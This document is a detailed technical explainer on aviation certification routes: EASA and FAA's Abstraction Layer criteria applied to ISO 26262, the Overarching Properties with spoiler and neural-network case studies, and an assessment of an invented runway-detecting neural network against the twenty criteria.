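The task force tried this method on part of ISO 26262. It planned to learn how carmakers use the standard, compare the chosen part with the criteria, record the gaps and suggest improvements to the criteria. EASA and FAA describe the experience as "very successful and efficient".

Because the trial report is unpublished, outsiders do not know which parts of ISO 26262 the group examined, which evaluation items it marked MET or what gaps it found. Copyright does not seem to be why the report is unpublished. Groups copy passages of the standard into a working table, but the user guide puts the marks and notes in a separate table because of copyright.

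The extent of the trial is also unclear. One set of slides from the Duvivier webinar calls the assessment "incomplete" and presents it as an example of how to assess a standard. Later in the same webinar, Karen Brack of Boeing showed a slide stating that ISO 26262 "has been assessed" and argued that the time was right to study its feasibility for hardware. Both descriptions could be accurate if Brack meant the trial. But the next phase starts from a list of gaps, and an incomplete assessment may have missed some.

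A public comparison from 2018, *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics*, gives a limited idea of the work involved. It compares DO-254 with the hardware processes that ISO 26262 requires at its most demanding level. Both standards work from the top down and describe activities in similar detail, but they use different terms, so an assessor has to interpret which activities are equivalent. The paper also notes that ISO 26262 does not describe how a company should deal with a certification body, but the criteria do not require a standard to cover this. The comparison cannot replace the trial report because it predates both the criteria and the current edition of ISO 26262.

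### From a graphics driver to a new advisory document

If the group decides to proceed, a feasibility phase begins. EASA and the FAA give the example of a graphics processor driver developed for cars under ISO 26262. A driver is the software through which other programs use a device. An avionics company that wanted to use this driver in a cockpit display would propose it to its regulator as a use case, obtain the supplier's records and examine what each gap in the standard means for the driver.

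Some gaps may be acceptable. For others, the company looks for extra work that would close the gap and decides what evidence would show that it had. For example, if the standard did not cover instructions added by a compiler, engineers could compare the driver's source code with its machine code. The supplier might already follow another car-industry standard that covers the missing activity. A gap that nobody can close could rule out the standard for some uses. The company also has to check that the driver is still worth using given the cost of the extra work.

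The company gives its regulator a confidential report and shares the lessons with the working group. EASA and FAA want enough use cases to cover the proposed levels and types of component, and these should come from more than one supplier. Otherwise one careful supplier's good practices could be mistaken for requirements of ISO 26262.

A company can instead propose a research project or use the driver in a real certification project, which serves as a pilot. In a pilot, EASA records the agreed approach in a certification review item, and the FAA records it in an issue paper. Both are formal records of a question that arises in one project and how the parties resolve it. They can't be shared in full, so the regulators collect the experience anonymously and publish a joint feasibility report.

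In the preparation phase, the regulators write a generic review item or issue paper that sets out the same extra activities for every project that uses the standard. They test this text in further certification projects until they are confident in it. EASA and FAA do not specify how many projects or how much time that would take.

EASA would then open a rulemaking task and the FAA a policy task to write a joint document, provisionally numbered 20-xxx. The document would have the same standing as AMC 20-115D and AMC 20-152A and their FAA counterparts. Under it, the agencies would accept ISO 26262 together with the work needed to close the standard's gaps. The display company could cite the document when applying for approval and would not have to show that the driver met the twenty criteria, which would remain outside the rules.

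### Why the criteria are not meant for single projects

EASA and FAA want to avoid inconsistent assessments of individual products. If two companies proposed the same graphics driver for similar displays, one certification team might accept a PARTIAL mark while another demanded months of additional tests. A public assessment lets people debate the mark once instead of for each product. The expected users are therefore standards bodies, trade associations and recognised working groups that publish their results.

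Even so, a company can use the criteria to argue for an alternative to DO-178C, and EASA already considers such alternatives product by product. In the Duvivier webinar, Collins Aerospace described an avionics product for a level D function that would contain a car-industry supplier's software, firmware and hardware. The company had held preliminary talks with an FAA specialist. It was trying to obtain the supplier's ISO 26262 records and working out how the supplier's process related to the gaps between ISO 26262 and the criteria. This is close to the project-by-project use that the regulators wanted to avoid, but the company was making the comparison itself, and the FAA could still judge the product under its ordinary rules.

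### The record since 2024

There is little public evidence of further use. The FAA page on the Abstraction Layer, last updated in April 2024, lists the task force's two public reports but no standard that has been assessed or accepted. EASA's list of *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM)* runs to November 2026, and its newest entries concern drones and aircrew. Work may still be in progress, and companies may be running confidential pilot projects.

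Aviation's own standards are also changing. Under RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240* (2024), a joint committee with EUROCAE is writing a supplement to DO-178C for ready-made and open-source software. The first edition is for levels C and D, and a second would add A and B. RTCA planned for the committee to approve the first edition by June 2024, but EUROCAE's page on the subgroup doing the work, *WG-117 SG-2*, lists it as a draft with a target of June 2026. The supplement could eventually help a company like Collins use a supplier's driver at level D without waiting for anyone to accept ISO 26262.

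RTCA and EUROCAE are also revising DO-254. Five weeks after the webinar, RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 243* (2024) named Brack as chair of the committee that was to plan the revision. The committee's input documents do not include the criteria, which is unsurprising for a committee that is updating aviation's own standard. An FAA status list (2025) includes a planned circular, AC 20-152B, to accept the revised DO-254, and a possible revision of AC 20-115D for the software supplement. The list covers only RTCA documents, so it would not show any plans for ISO 26262. The regulators may have to update the criteria once the revised DO-254 appears, because the task force drew them partly from the existing version.

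### From a claim about a standard to a claim about a product

If ISO 26262 completed the whole route, the regulators could defend a claim like this: developers who follow the standard and close the listed gaps achieve the results that the criteria call for, within stated limits on level and type of component. The marks, use cases and pilot projects would be the evidence. The claim could be true even if one particular graphics driver had a dangerous fault, because a good process does not guarantee a good product. To argue that the driver is safe in a cockpit display, the company would also have to establish the following:

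1. The results in the criteria are sufficient for software at the assigned level. The main support for this is the successful record of DO-178C and DO-254.
2. The supplier followed ISO 26262 when it developed this version of the driver, including any late changes.
3. The supplier's records are good enough to show this. Collins named the quality of such records as a risk, since evidence that satisfies carmakers may not satisfy an aviation regulator.
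4. Somebody completed the extra work needed to close each gap, and it succeeded for this driver.
5. The driver's requirements suit the aircraft. ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a component without a particular vehicle in mind, on the basis of assumptions about its use. A brief freeze may be tolerable on a car's entertainment screen but dangerous on a display that shows a pilot the aircraft's altitude.
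6. The driver works correctly with the aircraft's own processor and software, and the company has dealt with any functions the display does not need.
7. The system safety assessment identified the effects of a wrong or frozen display and assigned the right level.

Accepting ISO 26262 would establish, for regulatory purposes, that its criteria are sufficient, and would standardise the work needed to close gaps. The company would still have to show that the supplier did that work properly and that the driver is suitable for this display. A company using DO-178C has much the same task, but its regulator already knows what the records should look like.

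The extra work needs particular care because its value depends on why the missing activity mattered. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) reviews earlier guidance and research on ready-made hardware and criticizes additional assurance activities that have no stated rationale. The written rationales in the Abstraction Layer give assessors a better basis for judging the extra work. For example, if engineers explain that they are comparing the driver's source code with its machine code to look for functions the compiler added, a reviewer can ask whether their method would find one.

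## The Overarching Properties as a basis for explicit argument

The Overarching Properties are intent, correctness and innocuity. Their designers believe a regulator can safely approve any product that has all three. An argument from these properties is about the product from the start, unlike an assessment with the Abstraction Layer.

### Origins and early trials

The FAA began the work in December 2015 with a workshop for invited specialists from industry and government. According to Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding*, the aim was to condense the existing objectives for systems, software and hardware into a small set, at first called "meta-objectives". By September 2016 the group had three properties to present at a public FAA workshop in Texas. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, Holloway (2019) recalls opinions ranging from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready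 and rarin' to go". According to Patmos Engineering's *Overarching Properties*, people worried mostly about training, consistency, oversight, acceptance by other authorities and whether the approach would save any money.

During 2017 and 2018, a working group tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Some criteria applied to the product and others to the developer's processes. RESSAC, a European research project, found deficiencies in both kinds through case studies. The group then turned to explicit arguments, which an applicant would write and the regulator would evaluate. NASA published the final wording of the properties in July 2019, without criteria. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to writing and judging the arguments.

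### What the properties require

| Property | Statement | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. | People have written down accurately and fully what they need. |
| Correctness | Under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour. | The product does what they wrote down. |
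| Innocuity | No part of the implementation has an unacceptable impact if the defined intended behaviour does not require that part. | Nothing extra in the product does harm. |

The wording avoids familiar terms such as "requirements" and "verification". Holloway explains that people tend to ignore a written definition when they think they already know the word. The main terms have these meanings:

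| Term | Meaning | In the spoiler example |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour | The needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those that come from regulations and the safety assessment | The spoilers rise after landing and never in flight. |
| Defined intended behaviour | The record of the desired behaviour | The written requirement about arming, weight and wheel speed |
| Implementation | The item, or group of related items, for which a company seeks approval | The program and the computer that runs it |
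| Foreseeable operating conditions | All known normal and abnormal conditions, both outside and inside the system | Wet runways, bounced landings and noisy gear signals |
| Safety assessment | The work of identifying and classifying failure conditions, setting safety objectives, adding any behaviour needed to meet them and showing that the implementation does so | The analysis that classed raising the spoilers by mistake as catastrophic |
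| Unacceptable impact | An impact that compromises the safety assessment | A branch of the program raises the spoilers in the air. |

Before anyone can show that a product has the Overarching Properties, there must be a product, a definition of its intended behaviour, a list of failure conditions, records of the safety assessment and the operating conditions, and assigned development assurance levels.

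Eight constraints limit how an applicant may make the case. Four of them bear mainly on one property:

- Intent: The method of showing that the record is correct and complete must suit the development assurance level, so level A needs a stronger demonstration than level D.
- Correctness: If developers refine the product in several steps, they must define how they will show that the steps agree, and then do it.
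- Correctness: The product must work correctly in the complete system or in a representative environment.
- Innocuity: The safety assessment must address the whole implementation, including interactions between the extra parts and the required ones.

The other four apply to the demonstration as a whole. Developers must define their process and follow it, set criteria for the documents and results they use as evidence, and keep all that evidence under configuration and change control. They must also provide the data needed to manufacture identical copies and keep them airworthy.

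An applicant has to state two assumptions but does not have to justify them. The first is that stakeholders know enough to express the desired behaviour. The second is that the properties do not cover the performance of the safety assessment. Both limit what intent can guarantee. If nobody knows that ice can jam a spoiler half open, no stakeholder will ask for protection against it, and even a complete record of their needs will omit it.

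Holloway treats the sufficiency of the three properties as an assumption, separate from the question of whether a product has them. Since 2016, supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three properties but should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. The challenge is hard to win because desired behaviour includes everything that the regulations and the safety assessment require, so almost any flaw serious enough to prevent approval would mean that the product lacks one of the properties. The definitions therefore nearly guarantee sufficiency, but this makes it harder to show that a real product has the properties. Holloway adds that nobody has proved the current standards sufficient either, but those standards have a long record of success in service.

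### An argument about the spoilers

The product lacks intent because the original spoiler requirement does not account for the wheels spinning after take-off, even if the program has correctness because it follows that requirement perfectly. The applicant could add a condition that the thrust levers must be at idle, which they are not during take-off.

The applicant could now argue for intent from three premises. Pilots, maintenance staff and safety assessors have agreed on a list of needs, the requirement covers all of them, and engineers have checked the requirement against each phase of flight. An evaluator could dispute the check. Pilots arm the spoilers before landing and may bring the levers to idle while still in the air. If a faulty sensor then reported a wheel speed of 90 knots, the program would raise the spoilers, as required. The applicant would have to change the requirement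 again, perhaps so that two independent sensors must agree.

For correctness, the applicant could show that the detailed requirements agree with the high-level one, the code with the detailed requirements, and the executable program with the code. Holloway accepts such a chain if the applicant also explains why the links are enough for the particular product. Tests on the aircraft's own computer would provide further evidence. The evaluator might accept the whole chain and still ask whether the tests covered abnormal conditions, such as a computer that restarts during landing or a gear signal that flickers as the aircraft bounces.

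To argue for innocuity, the applicant must find everything in the program that no requirement calls for. Traces and structural coverage might reveal the branch that raises the spoilers when a maintenance switch is on. The applicant could keep this branch and argue that it is harmless because the switch is behind a panel that is locked in flight and nobody can open. An evaluator could reply that a short circuit might have the same effect as the switch, or that the search missed instructions added by the compiler.

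Holloway gives two reasons for allowing extra parts. Companies want to reuse existing items even when those items contain functions they do not need, and developers add derived requirements, such as the filter that ignores short gear signals. Safety staff should already have reviewed the filter, and innocuity provides an additional check.

### Comparison with the Abstraction Layer

| Question | Abstraction Layer | Overarching Properties |
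|---|---|---|
| What do people judge? | A development standard | A product |
| How did the designers derive it? | Bottom-up, from the processes in DO-178C, DO-254 and related documents | Top-down, from what a product needs in order to deserve approval |
| Who judges? | A working group of companies and regulators | The authority that approves the product |
| Must there be an explicit argument? | No. The group marks each evaluation item and explains any gap. | Yes, in the method adopted after the 2018 trials, although the three statements do not mention one |
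| Are learned components in scope? | No. The task force excluded them. | Yes. Nothing in the definitions excludes them, and researchers have tried several. |

The two derivations differ less than they appear to. Daw and Holloway insist that the properties express established principles in a new way and introduce no new ones. Several of the constraints also resemble criteria in the Abstraction Layer, such as PLAN DEFINITION, CONFIGURATION MANAGEMENT and TRANSFER.

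Innocuity and the criterion DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION address the same danger. A standard must require developers to look for unintended functions to satisfy the criterion, but the spoiler computer has innocuity only if it contains no harmful unintended functions, no matter how its developers looked for them.

A company could use a standard and the properties together. Holloway suggests that first-time users propose an existing guidance document as their process for ensuring that a product has the properties. If regulators ever accepted ISO 26262 with its gaps closed, a company could presumably propose that too.

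### A battery monitor with two neural networks

The argument for innocuity in the spoiler program relied on matching each part of the program to a requirement. Engineers usually can't do this with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from many numbers adjusted during training. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in a study that GE Research carried out for the FAA, reported in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*.

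The example is a monitor for a battery that keeps a flight data recorder running for ten minutes after the aircraft's main power fails. One neural network estimates how much charge is left, and the monitor orders a recharge if the estimate is 30% or less. Another estimates how much of its original capacity the battery still has, and the monitor calls for maintenance if that estimate is 70% or less. The monitor is meant to avoid unnecessary charging cycles and maintenance. It is level D because its worst failures are minor.

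The data came from four lithium-ion batteries that NASA had worn out in a laboratory. The team trained the capacity network on three of the batteries and tested it on the fourth. It trained the charge network on one battery and tested it on the other three. The properties applied only to the networks and the filters that stop abnormal readings from reaching them, while existing standards covered everything else.

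Paul and colleagues wrote general arguments that other projects could reuse. For intent, the requirements must be verifiable and cover all the stakeholders' constraints, the training data must be free of malicious samples, and the design must handle abnormal inputs. For correctness, the developers must have trained the network on the intended data, the test data must represent the foreseeable operating conditions, and the component must meet its requirements and respond properly to abnormal inputs.

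When the team applied these arguments to the charge network, it dropped the premises about malicious samples and about training on the intended data. It reasoned that training data resemble low-level requirements, which reviewers do not usually check at level D. An evaluator could dispute this analogy because a programmer may notice a strange low-level requirement, whereas training will build a corrupted sample into the network without anyone noticing. The team itself warns that later tests may not expose malicious samples.

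Since nobody could identify the unneeded parts of a network, the team argued for innocuity indirectly. If the safety assessment has found every harmful failure mode, the requirements mitigate all of them, and the component meets its requirements, then no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact. Paul and colleagues call this an ad hoc solution. The argument makes innocuity depend on correctness, and therefore on test data that represent the operating conditions. They concede that it may be impossible to guarantee such data when conditions vary continuously, as a battery's temperature does.

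The study produced a method and a partly completed case, in which some claims still lack evidence. Its most practical result came from the search for failure modes, which led the team to add safeguards so that the software never leaves a decision to a network when the readings are outside the range of the training data. The team considered the method promising and thought it could extend to higher levels, but wanted to rely less on DO-178C when deciding which premises apply.

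Daw and Holloway later reported that researchers established innocuity for the capacity network but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because of doubts about whether the data were representative. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument, in which innocuity depends on correctness. The later work may have argued for innocuity differently.

A level A example required a change to the innocuity argument. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a network estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from camera images. It may give a wrong answer for an ordinary image unlike any in its training data, and it cannot detect the mistake. In the revised argument, requirements on other equipment can therefore mitigate the failure. The hypothetical design has three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight management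 system announces a failure when all three outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This check would not detect the error if the networks agreed on a wrong position.

### ADIMA and its defeaters

In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) tried both the Overarching Properties and EASA's draft objectives for learned components on ADIMA, a system that identifies devices connected to an aircraft computer from their electrical behaviour. The prototype recognises LEDs of four colours and could control cabin lights at level D or emergency lights at level A. Mistaking another device for an LED could start a fire, so the team classed that failure as catastrophic.

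ADIMA measures how a device's voltage changes with current. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them, processes the resulting curve. It reconstructs familiar curves well, so a large error suggests that the device is not an LED in good condition. If the error is acceptable, a second network, the classifier, identifies the LED's colour. The team collected 1,600 curves for training and validation by measuring 20 LEDs of each colour 20 times.

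The classifier scored perfectly on those curves. But it also gave an LED colour to every motor and every empty socket in the tests, mostly with full confidence, so the system depends on the autoencoder to reject them. The autoencoder did so, but it was less reliable at judging wear, classing 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged LEDs as new. Luettig and colleagues consider this acceptable because an aged LED still lights up. An evaluator might disagree, since ADIMA's own requirement is less than 1% false negatives when it predicts an LED's health.

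The work met key EASA objectives but left 13 uncovered. Some of these do not apply at level D, and others require plans or independent staff that the project did not have. The team also set aside the objectives on ethics, explainability and human factors because ADIMA does not interact with the crew. The team found that the number of objectives hardly changes between level A and level D.

For the properties, Luettig and colleagues built an argument for the level A version and marked each necessary claim that their development work had not supported. These unsupported claims are defeaters, and they raise the following doubts:

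- Nobody can show that the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the networks should work, is complete, or that the data represent it.
- It is unclear which details of the model and its training a reviewer needs to examine.
- Developers may not have thought of every kind of device that someone could connect.
- There is no accepted measure of whether the test data are sufficient.
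- Developers cannot tell whether they have found every source of unintended behaviour.

One test illustrated the doubts about the ODD. The temperature data happened to include a different type of green LED, whose curve resembled that of a blue one. The autoencoder did not detect anything unusual.

According to Daw and Holloway, the properties revealed problems with the ODD and test coverage that other approaches had left implicit. The ADIMA study only partly supports this. While working through EASA's objectives, Luettig and colleagues also found that they had no reliable way to confirm that their data reflected the whole ODD or to decide how much data would be enough. Both methods revealed the same gap in the technology, but the argument also showed which claims about ADIMA would fail because of it.

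### How much is left to the evaluator

Critics say the properties are too abstract to be practical. DO-178C specifies the coverage an applicant must achieve at level A, but the three properties set no such requirement, so two evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same evidence. The 2018 trials support this criticism, because the working group could not produce satisfactory criteria after two years. Holloway acknowledges that the usual ways of evaluating arguments are not foolproof and take training and experience to use.

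Daw and Holloway reply that the properties are abstract on purpose, so that applicants can use them for technologies that no standard covers. They list 14 case studies: six on conventional software, three on development tools and five on AI. These show that engineers can build arguments from the properties for very different products, but they provide much less evidence about evaluating those arguments. The summaries include no example of an authority approving a product on the basis of such an argument, or of several evaluators judging the same argument independently, which would be the obvious test of consistency. Many of the studies also come from people who helped develop the approach, including Daw and Holloway.

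The flexibility of the properties also has drawbacks. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) applied them to three learned systems and found some common features but different strategies for showing assurance. Different strategies are reasonable for a collision-avoidance network and an engine monitor, but they give an evaluator little precedent. The properties also gave no guidance on which premises mattered at level D, so the team in the battery study went back to DO-178C to decide. Other applicants may do the same in similar cases.

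Detailed objectives also leave room for judgement about matters such as how much data ADIMA needed. An explicit argument at least makes the disputed judgement visible, so an evaluator can, for example, reject the analogy between training data and low-level requirements and say why. The critics are still right about consistency, because an applicant can't know in advance what will be sufficient until regulators have judged enough arguments to establish precedents.

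### Standing with the FAA

The properties are not FAA policy. Holloway described them in 2019 as an optional route that would supplement DO-178C and the other existing methods, and FAA slides from 2023 list them under research. The July 2026 report on runway alignment, which the FAA sponsored but does not treat as policy, states that the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as a basis for an alternative means of compliance for software, such as AI, that existing standards cannot cover. For now, a company that wants to use them must propose its own means of compliance and persuade the authority to accept it. Luettig and colleagues point out that this can make certification more complex, since the authority must approve the method before it can judge the evidence.

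## Testing a neural network against the twenty criteria

EASA and the FAA left machine learning out of the Abstraction Layer, so there is no official assessment of a neural network against its criteria. The assessment below, which does not come from the regulators or the task force, shows which parts of ordinary development assurance also apply to a learned component.

This section tests an invented runway detector. A camera in an aircraft's nose takes greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, and a program reports whether each image shows a runway. The program multiplies the brightness of every pixel by a number called a weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. It does this 24 times with different weights, combines the 24 results using a final set of weights, and reports a runway if the total exceeds a threshold. Training software sets the roughly 98,000 weights by running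 the program on 20,000 labelled images and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce errors. The developers then freeze the weights.

An assessor applies the criteria to a standard, so the exercise also needs a standard that describes normal practice. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes that practice in steps. Developers collect and label data, set some aside for testing, choose the network's architecture and training settings, train, test, and repeat with changes until the results are good enough. They then measure the finished network's quality on a final set of data that they use only once.

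For software at levels A to C, the twenty criteria fall into these groups:

| Result | Criteria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Met as written | PLAN DEFINITION, PLAN AGREEMENT, TRANSFER, FEEDBACK, CONFIGURATION MANAGEMENT, CHANGE MANAGEMENT, PROBLEM REPORTING, PROCESS ASSURANCE | They concern how people organise, record and check their work, whatever they are building. |
| Met only in form | COORDINATE EMERGING FUNCTIONALITY, SPECIFY DESIGN, VERIFY REQUIREMENTS, TOOLS | Developers can produce the evidence, but it does little for the purpose given in the rationale. |
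| Failed | SPECIFY REQUIREMENTS, REQUIREMENTS REALIZATION, TRANSFORMATION CONTROL, DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION | At least one central evaluation item is out of reach. |
| Not applicable | DOCUMENT FOR USE, DA FOR HW COTS IP, USER MODIFIABLE SOFTWARE | The detector is software, and its users cannot change it. |
| Depends on the approach | CONFIGURATION DATA ITEM | It applies only if developers treat the weights as a separate data file. |

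The results for the first group are mostly as expected. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) reach the same view of DO-178C in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. They consider its objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance achievable for a learned component at any level. Developers must do some unfamiliar work, such as keeping the random seeds and the versions of the software and hardware used for training so that they can reproduce the weights exactly. The network still satisfies PROBLEM REPORTING, although corrections are harder to contain. If a pilot reports that the detector mistook a canal for a runway, the developers can add images of canals and retrain, but this will change nearly all the weights and they will have to repeat every test.

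In the second group, the developers can describe the detector's architecture completely without knowing what any of its 24 units contributes. They can agree with the safety team on every function they knowingly added but cannot list the functions that training added. They can link every test image to a requirement, although, as Aravantinos and Diehl point out, nobody can expect a network to pass every test.

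### Complete requirements for a runway

SPECIFY REQUIREMENTS calls for a complete, correct and detailed record of what the item should do. A first attempt might read, "The software reports a runway whenever the image shows one." A reviewer would ask what counts as a runway. Some runways are grass, snow can hide the markings, and a taxiway alongside may look much the same. The developers could add a rule for each case, but a programmer still wouldn't know which patterns of pixels to look for.

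Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) use the same example in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*. They argue that neither text nor modelling techniques can define how a runway looks in all conditions of weather, light and sensor error. Developers therefore collect large numbers of images, "betting that the data experience will complete the requirement capture".

The training images might serve as requirements, but the set could not be complete. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a 2021 white paper by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, allows that training data could count as detailed requirements. Each labelled image would then be a precise requirement for one input. The set might be correct and consistent, but 20,000 such requirements would leave the correct output undefined for every other image, and the number of possible images of this size has nearly 10,000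 digits.

A written list of operating conditions makes gaps in a set of images easy to find if each image is tagged with the conditions it represents. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) did this in *Runway Sign Classifier* for a system that reads airport signs. Their list has three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset, which makes 1,296 combinations. The trace matrix they published covers 552 images, so most combinations have no image.

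Some networks would pass this criterion. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with simplified collision-avoidance systems, for which a very large table already gives the right advice at every point on a grid of possible encounters. The network is a compressed copy of this table. In the best designs, it reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and a small additional table corrected the rest. The original table provides a complete requirement, at least at the grid points, and engineers can check the network at each of them.

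The difficulty therefore comes mainly from the tasks that people give to networks. Engineers use a network for a task like runway detection because they can't break the task down into precise requirements. If they could, Aravantinos and Diehl observe, they could program it by hand.

### Weights without requirements

For software at levels A to C, REQUIREMENTS REALIZATION requires a recorded two-way link between each requirement and the code that implements it. The detector's code is a short loop that multiplies and adds. A reviewer can link it to the requirement in minutes, but the same loop with different weights could recognise handwritten digits. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) consider a network's trained parameters at least as important as the code that processes them.

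Suppose a reviewer asks which requirement the weight −0.113 implements. The developers can only reply that training produced it. Changing it slightly would shift the result for many images by a tiny amount, without adding or removing a function. For the same reason, nobody could identify a weight that should not be there, whereas in the spoiler program the branch that responds to a maintenance switch stood out because no requirement called for it.

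Aravantinos and Diehl suggest tracing the weights to the training images, the architecture and the training settings instead. These traces are useful because developers easily lose track of which version of a dataset they used. But they record each weight's origin, not the link to its purpose that the criterion requires. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes this gap in DO-178C's terms: the training process and the weights take the place of source code, and the requirements document specifies neither.

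In their 2022 analysis, Dmitriev and colleagues borrow a cleverer solution from model-based development. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. The network consists of simple arithmetic, so programmers can write code directly from it and trace every line back to it. The Abstraction Layer also lets developers express requirements as a model, so they could now meet REQUIREMENTS REALIZATION.

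The same link is missing one step earlier. At levels A to C, SPECIFY REQUIREMENTS also requires links between the item's requirements and the more detailed ones developers derive from them. Someone would have to show how a requirement about runways leads to 98,000 particular numbers.

### Training as a single step

TRANSFORMATION CONTROL calls for steps small enough to reveal mistakes. In the spoiler example, a reviewer could compare each step's result with the previous one.

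Training also has steps. If the software adjusts the weights after every 100 images and goes through all 20,000 images 50 times, it makes 10,000 adjustments. The developers could save the weights after each one, but they couldn't tell whether those weights were correct because they would have nothing to compare them with. For this criterion, training therefore counts as one step from labelled images to finished detector.

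The final test score also doesn't show where a mistake came from. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in any trained model. The type of model may be unable to represent the right function, the training data may be a poor sample of the real world, or training may stop at a mediocre solution when a better one exists. A detector that is correct on 97% of its test images could have any of these problems. The white paper's workgroup also tried to work out how a designer's mistake, such as starting with every weight at zero, would affect the safety of the whole system, but found this intractable because training is so opaque and complex.

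Developers can control the steps before and after training. Before training, two people can label the same images independently and compare the results. Afterward, engineers can run the same images through both the trained network and the program on the aircraft's computer, and look for differences. An assessor would probably mark the criterion on checking each step as PARTIAL. The criterion on detecting functions that a step has added would be NOT MET, because training is the step most likely to add them.

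### Full coverage from two photographs

The detector's code decides only whether a sum is negative, whether a loop has finished, and whether the total exceeds the threshold. Each decision has a single condition, so MC/DC, the strictest measure in DO-178C, is no harder to achieve than decision coverage. Two photographs, one with a runway and one without, would normally be enough for full coverage at level A.

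Larger networks behave the same way. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each network they studied. The inputs exercised 100% of the code every time but never activated more than 34% of a network's units.

Structural coverage works for ordinary software because unintended behaviour can be traced to a place in the code. Cofer (2022), in the talk *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, explains that such behaviour normally belongs to an identifiable feature, such as particular lines of code, whereas in a learned component it may emerge from the training data. If most of the runways in the training images have approach lights, for example, the detector may report a runway in any image with rows of lights, including one of a motorway at dusk, even though no line of code or single weight contains that function.

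The wording of DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION gives an assessor grounds for refusing to mark it as met. The coverage measure must suit the type of element, and the rationale is to rule out unexpected behaviour, which two photographs plainly do not do. An assessor in a hurry might still mark the criterion as met, because the developers used a well-defined method and left no gaps.

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead, which measures how many of a network's units the tests have activated. It is more demanding than code coverage but has a similar weakness. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), testers can easily find inputs that together activate every unit in a network, even when trivial adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) can still fool it. The runway detector has only 24 units, so a few images might activate them all. But its output depends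 on which units are active together, and there are almost 17 million possible combinations.

### Trust in the training software

Training software clearly falls under TOOLS, because it turns images, an architecture and settings into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into an executable program. Developers must therefore qualify it or catch its errors independently.

If a bug makes the training software skip the last image in every group of 100, the software will still produce a working detector, perhaps a slightly worse one. The developers cannot check the weights against the correct ones, because nobody knows the correct weights. They could train again with a different tool, but two correct tools may produce different weights from the same images because of rounding or the order of the images. Testing the finished detector does not depend on the tool, but it is unlikely to detect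 every error.

Qualification is possible in principle, though expensive for a large general-purpose package. It would show that the software makes its adjustments as specified, but a qualified tool would still produce a bad detector from mislabelled images. Qualifying a compiler achieves more, because people have already reviewed the source code it translates. The detector therefore meets TOOLS only in form.

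### Treating the weights as configuration data

A file of weights looks much like the settings file that holds the spoiler computer's 70-knot threshold, so developers might put it under CONFIGURATION DATA ITEM. EASA and FAA specify that this criterion replaces most of the others for the data file itself. The weights would then not have to meet REQUIREMENTS REALIZATION, TRANSFORMATION CONTROL or DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION, and the short loop of code that remained would pass all three.

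But developers would still have to define acceptable values and confirm that the file's contents are correct. For the spoilers, a requirement might permit any threshold from 60 to 80 knots, and a tester could confirm that the file contains 70. A requirement for the detector could permit any weight between −2 and 2, but nearly every set of 98,000 weights in that range would make a useless detector, so checking the file's range, format and number of entries would not show whether its contents are correct.

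The criterion also allows developers to verify the data by testing the program that uses it, which means relying on the test images again. At levels A to C, verification must cover each element of the data. As with code coverage, this requirement is too easy to meet, because processing a single image uses almost every weight.

Dmitriev and colleagues considered the same approach under DO-178C, which calls such a file a parameter data item, and rejected it because the standard would require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. The researchers consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for a large network that people cannot interpret. Classifying the weights as data changes which evaluation items apply, but developers still have to establish what the detector will do with an unfamiliar image.

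### Staying at level D

Several of the evaluation items that the detector fails do not apply to software at level D.

| Criterion | What no longer applies | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| SPECIFY REQUIREMENTS | Refining requirements until programmers can write code from them, linking the refined requirements to the originals, and ensuring that requirements are verifiable | Requirements must be unambiguous, complete, correct and consistent, and must include any added functions. |
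| REQUIREMENTS REALIZATION | Developing the code completely and correctly from the requirements, and linking the two | Developers must produce the executable program from the code in identified steps. |
| TRANSFORMATION CONTROL | Everything | Nothing |
| DETECT UNINTENDED FUNCTION | Everything | Nothing |
| TOOLS | Nothing | Everything |

Dmitriev and colleagues worked through the existing standards objective by objective and concluded that a level D network can satisfy all of them. They assume that developers train the network before installation and it does not change in flight. Developers write conventional requirements for the whole function, and the trained network serves as the low-level requirements. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so it does not matter that nobody can trace or review the weights. Testers check the program against the written requirements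 in the usual way. The same approach works for level D hardware under DO-254.

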